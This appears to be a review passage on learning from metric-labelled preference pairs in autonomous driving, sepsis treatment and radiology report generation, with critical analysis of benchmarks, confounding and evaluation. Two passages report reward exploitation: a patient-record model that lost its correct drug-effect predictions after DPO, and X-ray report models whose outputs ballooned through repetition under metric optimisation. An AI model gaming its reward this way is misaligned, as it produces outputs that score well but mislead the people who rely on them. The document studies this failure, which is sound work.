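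Best-against-worst pairs reduce collisions but barely affect how often the car leaves the road. The two near-miss rules reduce road departures most. With the default rule, departures fall from 2.7% to 1.9% of the 12,146 test scenes, or by about 100 scenes. This makes sense because a plan that resembles the human's drive but still scores badly has often slightly crossed the edge of the road.

The policy also seems to become slightly more cautious. Average progress rises by 0.3 points, but fewer plans now receive a zero for a violation. With the same rough correction for this as before, progress falls by about one point. Shang and colleagues' example scenes show the car slowing earlier after preference training.

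In the paper's table, the two near-miss rules improve on best-against-worst pairs by 0.4 and 0.7 points. The paper's text gives these gains as 0.9 and 1.2 points, but those are the table's figures for improvement over no preference training.

These differences could be due to chance. If DriveDPO varies between training runs as much as the planner that NAVSIM tested, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The full gain of 1.2 points is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the gain of 0.7 is less than one. The ablation also doesn't include a run with ten more passes of pretraining alone, so some of the 1.2-point gain may come from longer training.

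*S2Planner* (2026) may have used the test scenes to choose its near-miss rule. It notes that NAVSIM has no standard validation split, and its ablation figures match the headline results on the test set. Any resulting bias is probably small because there were only two rules to choose from.

### In what sense the training is offline

The training is offline in the practical sense that all the scenes come from recordings and a bad plan can't hurt anyone. But the policy gets much more information than it would from a standard offline dataset, because the simulator scores thousands of plans that nobody drove for each scene.

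Each scene also involves a single decision. The policy picks a plan, the simulator returns one score, and the scene ends. Training doesn't have to estimate the value of later states, so it avoids the main source of overestimated values in other offline methods.

The labels depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which replays other road users' recorded movements, so those road users don't react to the plan. This is fairly realistic for a plan close to the human's drive, because the recorded movements were partly a response to that drive. The simulation becomes less realistic the more a plan differs from the human's drive.

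Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe scoring errors for both aggressive and cautious plans. A plan that cuts in closely in front of another car can look safe because the other car keeps to its recorded path. In real traffic, the other driver might brake or swerve and cause a new conflict. A plan that keeps well away from everyone gets high safety scores, but in real traffic it can leave the car waiting indefinitely for a gap.

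Data support still matters, even though the simulator can score any plan, because the scores are most trustworthy near the recorded drive. The similarity term in the pretraining target lowers the probability of plans far from that drive. This acts much like pessimism, although Shang and colleagues introduced the term to make the driving more human-like.

The simulator also needs a detailed map of each scene and the positions of the surrounding objects for the full four seconds. The trained policy needs only sensor data, the car's own motion and a navigation command. Shang and colleagues say the scarcity of suitable simulators limits how much data their method can use, and they hope later methods will work without annotated objects and maps.

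### What the benchmark results prove

DriveDPO scores 90.0 on PDMS, the same metric used to label its training pairs. The test scenes are new, and the policy chooses a plan from sensor data without access to the simulator, so the result shows that it learned to recognise plans that score well. The score is much weaker evidence that these plans are safe, because an error in PDMS affects the labels and the evaluation in the same way. For example, PDMS does not check for traffic lights, so a policy that runs a red light loses no points unless the plan also fails another check. The benchmark's second version added checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

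PDMS has some independent support as a measure of planners. *NAVSIM* compared it with closed-loop simulation, in which the planner keeps updating its plan as the car moves. On 396 scenarios, PDMS agreed with the closed-loop scores better than distance from the human's path did. However, the other cars in these simulations also followed their recorded paths by default.

Wang and colleagues made a more demanding comparison using the benchmark Bench2Drive, in which a planner drives 220 short routes through a simulated world where other road users react to it. For eight planners with published results on both benchmarks, the rank correlation between PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. SafeDrive's rank differed most, at third on PDMS and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving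 much more heavily than PDMS does.

The high correlation of 0.90 comes from comparing planners with different networks, sensors and training data, and a better network will tend to do well on both benchmarks. It does not show whether training one planner on PDMS labels would also raise its Bench2Drive score, as PDMS could become a less reliable measure once a policy optimises it. Wang and colleagues warn that the relationship may be stronger or weaker within one design than across designs.

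Shang and colleagues report a Bench2Drive result for a version of DriveDPO trained on that benchmark's data. It had a driving score of 62.02 and completed 30.62% of the routes without a violation. The strongest planner they compared it with scored 59.90 and completed 30.00% without a violation, which is one or two fewer routes. According to Wang and colleagues, a single model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, so DriveDPO's lead may be due to chance. Its comfort score was 26.79, well below the 46.01 of an older planner. Several later planners have reached driving scores above 80.

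If DriveDPO were added to Wang and colleagues' eight planners, its scores would rank it fourth of nine on PDMS and sixth on Bench2Drive. This hints that its PDMS overstates how well it drives, but the two scores come from separately trained models. The most useful experiment would run the same planner on Bench2Drive with and without preference training, but Shang and colleagues report only the full system. Their Bench2Drive result therefore shows that the whole method can produce a working planner when traffic reacts, but not how much the preference labels contributed.

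### Choosing the winner by clearance

*DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) keeps DriveDPO's way of choosing the rejected plan but changes how the preferred one is chosen. The policy is a large network that generates a video of the next few seconds and a plan for the car. A fixed geometric program, the referee, labels the plans. It simulates each plan with the benchmark's vehicle model and checks the car's centre and four corners at every moment against a map of the drivable area and a map of the space that other vehicles occupy. It counts violations and measures the plan's smallest clearance, which is the closest the car comes to any hazard, but does not measure progress or comfort.

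For each training scene, the policy samples five plans. The scene is used only if at least one plan passes both checks and at least one fails. The preferred plan is the passing plan with the largest clearance, and the rejected plan is the failing plan closest to the human's path. This procedure produced only 462 pairs. Training on them raised the policy's score on the benchmark's extended metric from 90.69 to 91.61, a gain of 0.92 points with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.13.

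When Yu and colleagues instead preferred the passing plan closest to the human's path, the gain was 0.63. This fits the DriveDPO ablation, where the policy trained on PDMS alone kept too little margin. Clearance measures that margin directly, and in this experiment choosing plans by clearance worked better than choosing them by closeness to the human's path. In another run, they trained on the preferred plans without comparing them with the rejected ones, and the gain was 0.56, so the comparison accounts for roughly 0.36 points. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test scenes, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

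Yu and colleagues also checked the referee's accuracy on 1,060 test scenes in which the original policy had failed a safety check, sampling five plans for each scene. The referee matched the official simulator on 91.0% of the checks, while labeling every plan safe would have matched it on 73.5%. Of the plans the referee flagged for leaving the road, 99.5% did leave it, but the referee missed 37% of the actual departures. Rejected plans are therefore very likely to be bad, but some plans that pass may be bad too. Choosing the passing plan with the largest clearance should reduce the risk of picking a bad one.

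The referee needs accurate maps to label the training plans. It can also check plans while the car is driving, using maps that a network predicts from camera images. After preference training, this check made no measurable difference, which suggests that the policy had already learned most of what the referee could correct. The evaluation used recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, and the official metric includes the same two geometric checks used to compute the labels.

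### Training without pairs

DriveDPO uses only two of its 1,024 sampled plans. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* presents EMPlan, a planner that uses many more. It starts from 256 typical plans, adjusts each to the scene, and keeps the quarter closest to the human driver's path. A reward combines the simulator's sub-scores with similarity to the human's path on a logarithmic scale. Plans with rewards above −0.6 are labeled desirable, and those below −1.0 are labeled undesirable.

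For each plan, the program measures how much the policy has raised or lowered the plan's probability since pretraining. It averages this change over the plans between the desirable and undesirable ones. The loss pushes the change for desirable plans above that average and the change for undesirable plans below it. This method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, was designed for language models. It can learn from a scene that contains only desirable plans or only undesirable ones, where a pair would be impossible.

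Fixed thresholds don't account for a scene's difficulty, a problem that pairing plans within a scene avoids. In a difficult scene, the best available plan may score below −1.0, and the loss then lowers its probability along with those of worse plans. In an easy scene, mediocre plans may count as desirable. The reference point adjusts for changes in the policy's probabilities but doesn't correct how the thresholds sort the plans.

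EMPlan scored 88.3 before this training and 89.6 after it. The 1.3-point gain can't be confidently credited to the preference labels, because the second stage also trained the network directly on the reward for every plan, and the ablation has no run with that signal alone. A variant that kept the preference labels but used the original sub-scores as the direct signal reached 89.0, so the choice of direct signal accounts for about half of the gain. EMPlan needs a simulator for its labels, as DriveDPO does, and its developers have not yet tested it in reactive traffic.

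### The method's place in 2026

By 2026 a PDMS of 90 was no longer exceptional. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* collects results for 21 planners, 18 of which score between 89 and 92, and warns that small differences in this range are hard to interpret. The survey classifies NAVSIM's first version as a test on recorded data with simulated metrics, because the planner never has to respond to the consequences of its own driving. Many of the planners it covers use PDMS or a similar score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, without converting it into preference pairs.

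Preference pairs can also come from real failures. The survey describes TakeAD, which makes pairs from moments when an expert had to take over from the planner. It scored 71.39 on Bench2Drive, against DriveDPO's 62.02. The two systems differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the labels. However, takeovers record situations that a simulator with fixed traffic can miss.

The highest PDMS results now come from using the scores more directly. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) vary the human driver's recorded path to produce thousands of alternatives for each scene, then score them in simulation. The planner learns to imitate the best alternatives, and a separate network, trained on both good and bad ones, learns to predict the scores. The planner reached a PDMS of 95.1 with NAVSIM's data alone and 95.6 with additional simulated scenes.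 Training can also include a loss for ranking pairs, but Rao and colleagues switched it off for the 95.1 result.

Both results are above the human drivers' 94.8. The 95.1 version scores 99.2 on collisions, 99.2 on drivable area and 96.8 on time to collision, while the human drivers score 100 on all three. Its advantage comes entirely from progress, where it scores 92.9 and the human drivers score 87.5.

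## Learning a treatment reward from scored patient records

Tan and colleagues build preference pairs for sepsis treatment in a method they call Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards, or CN-PR. The two treatments in a pair belong to different patients, unlike two driving plans for the same scene. The labels come from a language model's grades of the patients' discharge summaries. They use fixed clinical metrics only as competing rewards, applied directly rather than through pairs.

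### Grading the summaries

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. Each admission has one discharge summary. Tan and colleagues keep its narrative sections, including the hospital course and the patient's condition and destination at discharge, and drop laboratory tables and imaging reports. They add a header with the patient's dialysis status, initial organ-failure score and length of stay. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model with no special training for the task, then assigns a grade:

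- 5: survival with a good recovery
- 4: survival with a partial recovery and significant remaining illness
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage, such as a new dependence on dialysis, or discharge to a hospice
- 2: death after a prolonged or largely unavoidable decline
- 1: sudden or early death that better care might have prevented

The difference between grades 1 and 2 partly accounts for how sick the patient was on arrival, because the instructions assign a 2 to deaths from overwhelming illness. The grades for survivors account for this much less, since they describe how the patient ended up regardless of how sick the patient was at the start, except for patients who were already on dialysis.

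The model also gives each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1, which is high when the text clearly describes how doctors treated the sepsis. In one example, a man with low blood pressure briefly needed a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), received two coronary stents and went home. The model gave him a grade of 4 and his summary a relevance score of 0.82.

### From grades to a reward

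In each pair, the patient with the higher grade is the winner. For a pair with a grade gap $\Delta$ and relevance scores $\eta_w$ and $\eta_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Delta\,\eta_w\,\eta_l\,\log\Bigl(1 + e^{\,m - (R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l))}\Bigr), \qquad m = m_0 + \alpha\Delta$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin $m$ and a weight in front, both of which grow with the grade gap. Another term penalises large rewards.

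Suppose the man with the stents is paired with a patient who died after a long decline and whose record has a grade of 2 and a relevance of 0.90. The pair's weight is 2 × 0.82 × 0.90, or 1.48. If $m_0$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, the margin is 1.5. When the man's total reward is 1.0 higher than the other patient's, the two patients are ranked correctly, but the gap is smaller than the margin and the loss is 1.44. At a gap of 3.0, the loss falls to 0.30. A pair with grades of 5 and 4 and relevance scores of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and its loss at a reward gap of 1.0 is 0.17.

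Training therefore concentrates on pairs with very different grades. Every pair with a grade gap of 3 or more includes a patient who died, so survival strongly influences the reward even though the scale was designed to measure more than survival.

The trained network gives a reward to each four-hour step. Tan and colleagues clip extreme values and map the rest into the range from −1 to 1 with $\tanh(r/c)$. This preserves the order of individual steps but can change the order of whole stays. For example, a stay with step rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than a stay with rewards of 1 and 1. With $c = 1$, the transformed totals are 0.995 for the first stay and 1.52 for the second, so the order is reversed.

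Conservative Q-learning then trains the policy on these rewards. The policy uses only the 48 measurements and patient details, so a hospital could run it without written notes.

### The competing rewards

Tan and colleagues train three more policies with the same algorithm, using rewards based on mortality, organ failure and vital signs.

The mortality reward is zero until the last step, then positive for survival and negative for death. It is hard to misspecify, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes, but its sparsity makes learning slower and value estimates noisier. To give feedback at every step, *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead rewards each fall in a patient's predicted risk of death.

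The second reward uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which adds up scores for six organ systems, and lactate, which tends to rise in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives the coefficients of a common version:

$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbf{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

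A two-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.25, while a 1-unit rise in lactate lowers it by 1.52. At the end, survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. A fall in SOFA from 12 to 4 over the whole stay adds only 1.0. In this version, survival and lactate therefore matter far more than the organ-failure score. Tan and colleagues use a variant that also penalises the number of failing organs.

The third reward uses the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which combines vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure. The reward at each step before the last is minus the score divided by 20, and the reward at the last step is −1 for death or 0 for survival. A patient who dies early can get a higher total than one who survives, because death ends the penalties sooner. For example, a patient with a constant NEWS2 of 10 who dies at the third step has a total of −2.0, while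 a patient with a constant NEWS2 of 5 who survives all 18 steps has a total of −4.25.

### Agreement with clinicians

Three clinicians, apparently co-authors of the paper, independently graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.910 between the model and a clinician, and 0.917 between two clinicians. The model gave the same grade as a clinician in 72% of cases and was within one point in 98.9%.

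This is good evidence that the model can replace a clinician in reading the summaries. Part of the agreement is easy to achieve, since a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died, which alone separates grades 1 and 2 from the rest. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 with the model and 0.684 between clinicians.

The audit can't show whether the grade measures the quality of treatment. The clinicians and the model read the same text, so an omission in the summary would affect both. A patient with a mild infection can get a 5 after mediocre care, and everyone who reads the summary can agree on that grade.

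### What the learned reward tracks

Tan and colleagues add up each reward over a patient's stay and compare the totals with outcomes. The table shows the rank correlations in the Boston data. Support-free days are days in the first week when the patient is alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis. The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice to 7 for going home.

| Reward | Death | Support-free days | Time to shock resolution | Vasopressor dose | Discharge score |
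|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Mortality | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| CN-PR with shuffled grades | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

The mortality reward is computed from survival, and its correlation of −0.64 with death is about as strong as it can be. Only 15.3% of the patients died, which limits the possible rank correlation. If every survivor had a higher total than every patient who died, with no ties, the correlation would have a size of $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the death rate, or about 0.62. Ties can raise this a little. The correlation for CN-PR is only a little weaker than the one for the mortality reward.

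The shuffled row is a control in which Tan and colleagues reassigned the grades among patients at random and trained the reward again. The correlations nearly vanished, so the training procedure doesn't create them by itself. Shuffling also breaks any link between the grades and how sick the patients were, so the control can't show whether the original reward reflects good treatment or mild illness.

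CN-PR leads on the discharge score partly because the summary includes the patient's destination and the instructions tell the model that going home generally reflects good recovery. The header also gives dialysis status, which overlaps with support-free days. The grading scheme partly produces the correlation with death too, because it reserves the two lowest grades for patients who died.

The external test avoids some of this overlap. Tan and colleagues trained a second reward model on the measurements that the Boston data share with a database of 4,404 sepsis patients in Amsterdam. They then applied it to the Amsterdam patients without retraining it or using any summaries of their records. Its correlation with support-free days was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the mortality reward, and its correlation with death was −0.69, compared with −0.76. The reward has therefore learned a pattern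 in the measurements and treatments that holds at another hospital. However, doctors in Amsterdam also give more treatment to sicker patients, so the pattern may still be largely severity.

### Sicker patients receive more treatment

A useful treatment can look harmful when sicker patients are more likely to receive it. Suppose 1,000 patients have similar recorded measurements, but 200 of them are much sicker in ways their records don't show. Doctors notice this at the bedside and give a high vasopressor dose to 180 of the sicker patients and 80 of the other 800. Assume the dose cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% for the sicker patients and from 5% to 4% for the rest.

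About 75 of the 260 treated patients (29%) die, compared with 46 of the 740 untreated patients (6%). If a program pairs treated with untreated patients at random and keeps the pairs in which exactly one died, 86% of the labels favour the untreated patient. A reward model trained on these labels will penalise a dose that helps everyone, and a larger dataset will make this wrong conclusion more certain.

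The reward model can correct for severity that appears in the measurements. For example, if it gives low rewards to high lactate, it can account for a bad outcome without giving the drug a low reward. The 48 measurements and details cover much of what doctors use, but they leave out some things, such as how a patient looks. The sampling rules that Tan and colleagues describe don't match the two patients in a pair by severity.

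In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) found this kind of error in a model that continues patient records. They compared the model's continuations for the same patient with and without a drug. The model got the direction right for four of ten known drug effects. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but the model predicted higher glucose after insulin, presumably because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high. Scrambling the patient's history halved the correctly predicted effect of steroids on glucose but left the false insulin effect almost unchanged.

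Tan and colleagues' learned reward shows a pattern that could have a similar cause. It consistently penalises higher doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with a SOFA score below 5, and favours moderate over minimal treatment for those above 15. This is clinically plausible, since mildly ill patients rarely need high doses. But the few who got them may also have been sicker than their SOFA scores suggest, and the two explanations are hard to separate using the records.

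### Comparing the policy with the doctors

Tan and colleagues can't try their policy on patients, so they measure how far the doctors' treatment was from its recommendations. Each drug has five dose levels. If the policy recommends level 1 fluids and no vasopressor, and the doctor gives level 3 fluids and level 1 vasopressor, the distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}$, or 2.24. They average this distance over each patient's stay and use a regression to relate it to outcomes, adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity at the start. They take worse outcomes at larger distances as a sign that the policy agrees with good care.

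The table shows the change in each outcome for an increase of one standard deviation in distance.

| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate | Mortality | NEWS2 | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Support-free days | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours to shock resolution | 7.79 | 5.35 | 5.12 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 60.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |

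For CN-PR, this means 62% higher odds of death and almost eight more hours of shock. Its association with death is roughly the same as the mortality policy's, and its associations with the other outcomes are larger. The pattern was similar in Amsterdam, where the policies were retrained, with a log-odds of 0.54 for CN-PR and 0.58 for the mortality policy.

These results are much weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that never treated anyone would probably also do well. The distance between its doses and the doctors' would equal the dose the doctors gave. Doctors raise doses when patients deteriorate, and the regression adjusts only for severity at the start, so a larger distance would go with more deaths. It would also automatically go with more fluid use. Two of the other outcomes overlap with treatment by definition, since any step with a vasopressor counts as shock and a day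 on a vasopressor doesn't count as support-free.

The random policy shows that this is a real problem. It contains no medical knowledge, yet patients whose treatment was further from it had more support-free days and came out of shock about four hours sooner, both statistically significant associations. They probably arise because random recommendations are on average furthest from the lowest and highest dose levels, and many healthier patients receive the lowest. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but the difference in time spent in shock is more than half as large as CN-PR's.

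CN-PR recommends little treatment for milder cases and moderate fluids with selective vasopressors for severe ones. A tendency towards low doses could still explain part of its advantage, and the comparison would be more convincing if it included a policy that always recommends no treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found a similar tendency in its learned fluid policy, which was closer to giving no fluids than to the doctors' choices. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) warns that offline methods may recommend too little treatment when some treatments are much more common in the records than others.

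Researchers in this field have long tested policies by how far they depart from doctors' decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) compared this distance with mortality and found that, for patients with SOFA scores above 15, exact agreement with the policy was not associated with the best outcomes. The usual alternative is to estimate a policy's value from the records under a fixed reward. Tan and colleagues reject this because each of their policies has a different reward, which would make the values incomparable. Value estimates can also be inconclusive. When *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applied its method at a second hospital site, the confidence interval for the gain over clinicians included zero. Researchers still dispute whether sepsis policies learned from such records are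 clinically useful, as *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) notes about an earlier version of the Boston database.

### Is survival a good training signal?

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue for using survival to check a reward rather than as the reward itself. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment. An algorithm that learns from survival can therefore credit or blame treatments that made no difference, which they call superstitious learning. They also object that survival is known only after the treatment decisions, and want the training signal to depend on what doctors could know at the time.

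The argument combines two problems, luck and severity. Lucky and unlucky outcomes tend to balance out as the number of patients grows, but differences in severity don't if severity also influences treatment. Replacing survival with physiological measurements gives faster feedback but doesn't solve the severity problem, since sicker patients also have worse measurements after treatment.

Xu and colleagues' system, medR, uses a language model to write a reward function as code. The function calculates a health score from selected measurements, giving less weight to old readings, and rewards improvement from one step to the next. It then subtracts a penalty for the dose, to discourage heavy treatment that improves the measurements but harms the patient later. This penalty may be sensible, but it can't correct a reward that already undervalues treatment, because it also pushes the policy toward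 less treatment. Survival still has some influence on the reward, because the researchers choose among candidate functions partly by how well each function's total reward matches survival and stable SOFA scores.

The argument against using survival as the reward is stronger than the experimental evidence against it. On 7,501 sepsis patients, the policy trained on mortality had an estimated value of −45.3, compared with −54.5 for the doctors, −13.1 for a policy trained on SOFA and −12.4 for medR. But these values were calculated with another reward written by a language model. If that reward also measures physiological stability at each step, it will favor policies trained on similar signals. In a separate dialysis task, the mortality policy did about as well as medR, at −35.0 compared with −34.7.

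Xu and colleagues found that total rewards based only on SOFA did not track mortality well in their data. They also warn that rewarding stability can lead a policy to keep patients stable without helping them recover.

Xu and colleagues also tested a reward assigned directly by a language model. The model received the whole stay and its outcome, then distributed 15 points of credit or blame among the steps. This reward scored −17.9 on sepsis, worse than medR. They attribute the poor result to hindsight. Tan and colleagues' grades also use hindsight, but their language model grades only the stay as a whole. The reward network must infer which steps matter by comparing thousands of patients, so a made-up explanation for one patient should distort the reward less.

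### Pairs made directly from clinical scores

A search of computer-science preprints found no study that forms preference pairs directly from SOFA, NEWS2 or time in the healthy glucose range, though one may exist in the medical journals. Researchers normally use these metrics as rewards. *TECM* (2025) rewards a drop in SOFA when choosing heparin treatment for surgical sepsis. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, uses a SOFA-based reward with a penalty for vasopressors and keeps lactate as a separate safety measure, which can reveal harm that the reward misses.

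In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) label each time step in insulin dosing records with a reward from −1 to 1. They avoid comparing pairs of records because insulin acts over a long period, so a preference between two long records doesn't show which doses were responsible. In their experiments on simulated patients, fixed functions supply the rewards in place of people. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) do compare pairs, and one of their tests uses a sepsis simulator, but the preferences come from the simulator's hidden reward.

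In the closest case, Sainsbury and colleagues used DPO to train their record-generating model further, with a reward based on biomarkers. The model predicted the direction of all three tested drug effects correctly before this training and none of them afterwards. They attribute this to the model exploiting the reward, which covered the same kind of outcome as the tests. Their model predicts records and doesn't choose treatments, so the result may not apply to a treatment policy.

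Anyone who made preference pairs from SOFA would first have to decide whether to compare final scores or improvements. If one patient goes from 12 to 8 and another from 4 to 3, the second has the better final score, but the first improved more. Pairing patients with similar initial scores would reduce this problem, but they could still differ in severity that SOFA doesn't measure. SOFA also counts vasopressor doses as a sign of circulatory failure, so starting a vasopressor can raise a patient's score and make the treatment lose the comparison before the drug has had time to work. A patient who dies has no later score, so the designer needs a separate rule to rank deaths against poor recoveries.

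## What is saved in annotation and in exposure to danger

Each human judgement takes time, whereas most of the work on a metric comes before it produces its first label. The saving from using a metric therefore depends on how many labels the training needs, who would otherwise provide them, and whether the metric's data and software already exist.

### The price of a label

If DriveDPO makes one pair per scene in each of its ten passes through about 103,000 scenes, it needs about 1.03 million labels. At ten seconds per label, a person would need about 2,860 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the labels would cost about $86,000. People would also have to keep pace with training, because the pairs come from plans that the current policy samples. A program can look up the scores, since the simulator has already scored every candidate plan for pretraining.

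This estimate of the saving is too high, because anyone paying for labels would use fewer. DriveReferee improved its planner with only 462 pairs, which a person could label in 77 minutes at the same speed.

Medical labels take longer to produce and require higher-paid people. At five minutes per discharge summary, a clinician would need about 2,100 hours to grade one for each of the 25,370 sepsis stays. Tan and colleagues used a language model instead. Three clinicians checked it by grading 150 summaries each, which would take about 38 hours in total at the same speed.

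Suppose a metric costs $200,000 to set up and almost nothing per label afterwards. Driving labels at $30 an hour cost 8.3 cents each, so the metric breaks even after 2.4 million labels. Clinical grades at an assumed $150 an hour cost $12.50 each, so it breaks even after 16,000. Building a simulator, with maps and the positions of all surrounding traffic, would make little sense just to avoid $86,000 of labelling. NAVSIM already existed as a benchmark, so Shang and colleagues mainly had to pay for computing.

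### Reusing radiologists' reports

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the cost of collecting radiologists' preferences at scale prohibitive but gives no price. It avoids that cost by reusing reports that radiologists have already written.

The method starts from CheXagent, a model that receives one or two chest X-rays and writes the findings section of a report. The model writes four reports for each of 80,000 training examples. A metric scores each report by comparing its text with the radiologist's report on the same images, so it doesn't need the X-rays themselves. The highest- and lowest-scoring reports form a preference pair. The program drops an example if all four scores are equal (under 2% of cases).

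Hein and colleagues tried two metrics. GREEN uses a language model specialised in radiology to grade a report against the reference, and BERTScore measures the general similarity of two texts, with no medical component. The team also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, CheXagent-2, on about 148,000 examples.

The table shows the results of DPO training on test images. CheXbert, which was not used for the labelling, identifies up to 14 findings in each report, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and gives a score out of 100 for how well the generated report agrees with the radiologist's.

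| Model | Metric used for labels | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None | 0.249 | 0.856 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent | GREEN | 0.325 | 0.862 | 51.4 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore | 0.285 | 0.869 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | None | 0.326 | 0.888 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2 | GREEN | 0.387 | 0.891 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore | 0.352 | 0.896 | 55.0 |

As expected, each metric rises most when the labels are computed from it. The CheXbert scores are better evidence of a real improvement because neither set of labels comes from CheXbert. For CheXagent, these scores rise with both kinds of label and, surprisingly, rise more with labels from BERTScore, the general-purpose metric. The results for CheXagent-2 are much weaker. Its average barely changes with BERTScore labels and rises by only 1.3 points with GREEN labels. All these figures come from single training runs. CheXbert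 also relies on the same reference reports as the other two metrics, so it can't reveal errors in those reports.

Training on GREEN labels also made the reports longer. The preferred reports in CheXagent's pairs averaged 56.3 words, 7% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 52.7. When Hein and colleagues chose the DPO settings with the best GREEN score, the model's reports grew from an average of 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words.

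To correct for this, they divided the score of any overlong report by its length relative to the reference:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{length}/\text{reference length},\ 1)}$$

With the length correction, a report with a GREEN score of 0.6 that is twice as long as the reference gets 0.3. The settings with the best corrected score produced reports averaging 68.7 words. Hein and colleagues used the correction only to choose settings, because they lacked the computing power to relabel the pairs and train again. They varied only $\beta$ among the DPO settings, so the same slightly biased labels could produce either mild or severe growth in report length, depending on how far $\beta$ let the policy move.

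CheXagent-2's reports grew from 46.8 to 60.9 words with the settings that scored better on GREEN. The new length is close to the radiologists' average, so the increase may be an improvement.

One radiologist examined reports on three cases. In one, the trained CheXagent-2 reported fluid around both lungs that the original model had missed. Three cases are too few to show how often the training helps, and Hein and colleagues call for larger studies with radiologists.

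The method saves new annotation by using reference reports that radiologists had already spent time writing for every example. Having radiologists look at each X-ray and choose the best and worst of four reports would take about 2,700 hours for the 80,000 examples, assuming two minutes each. But a hospital that wanted to use the method for a new kind of scan would first need thousands of reports on such scans. The labels also depend on how complete the reports are. If a radiologist left out a finding, a generated report that correctly mentions it can be ranked below one that doesn't.

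### Less exposure to danger

Training on recorded data requires no exploratory actions. In ordinary preference learning, a robot may have to carry out a behaviour so that a person can compare it with another, which Shin and colleagues note can be unsafe. With a fixed dataset, the comparison uses segments that the robot has already performed. People can label recordings too, so this benefit doesn't depend on the metric. The protection ends when the policy first drives a car or treats a patient, and the policy may then meet situations that the dataset doesn't cover.

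A simulator or a text generator also lets researchers label dangerous behaviour that nobody has carried out. DriveDPO's rejected plans crash only in simulation, and no doctor acts on the rejected X-ray reports. Sepsis records don't offer this benefit, because the lowest grades belong to real patients who died. Even with a simulator, the labels cover only failures that the policy proposes and the simulator detects, so a deployed policy can still fail in other ways.

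The designer can also write safety rules into the label. PDMS, for example, gives a score of zero to any plan that leaves the road. Such a rule applies equally to every pair, and anyone can inspect it. But it constrains only the labels, so the policy can still break it. The preference loss makes a rejected plan less probable without ruling it out, and the trained DriveDPO policy still left the road in 1.9% of test scenes. The labels also omit any safety rule that the metric omits, such as stopping at red lights.

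Comparisons have a further weakness as safety labels, because the better of two trajectories may still be unsafe. Suppose each collision or near miss adds to a trajectory's cost, and the task allows a total cost of 25. If one trajectory has a cost of 60 and another has a cost of 40, the second is preferred but is still far over the limit. A safety method therefore needs some information about the limit.

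### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses 200 yes-or-no labels of whether a trajectory is safe. In its 15 simulated tasks, robots must keep below a speed limit or avoid hazards. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget of 20 or 25, depending on the task.

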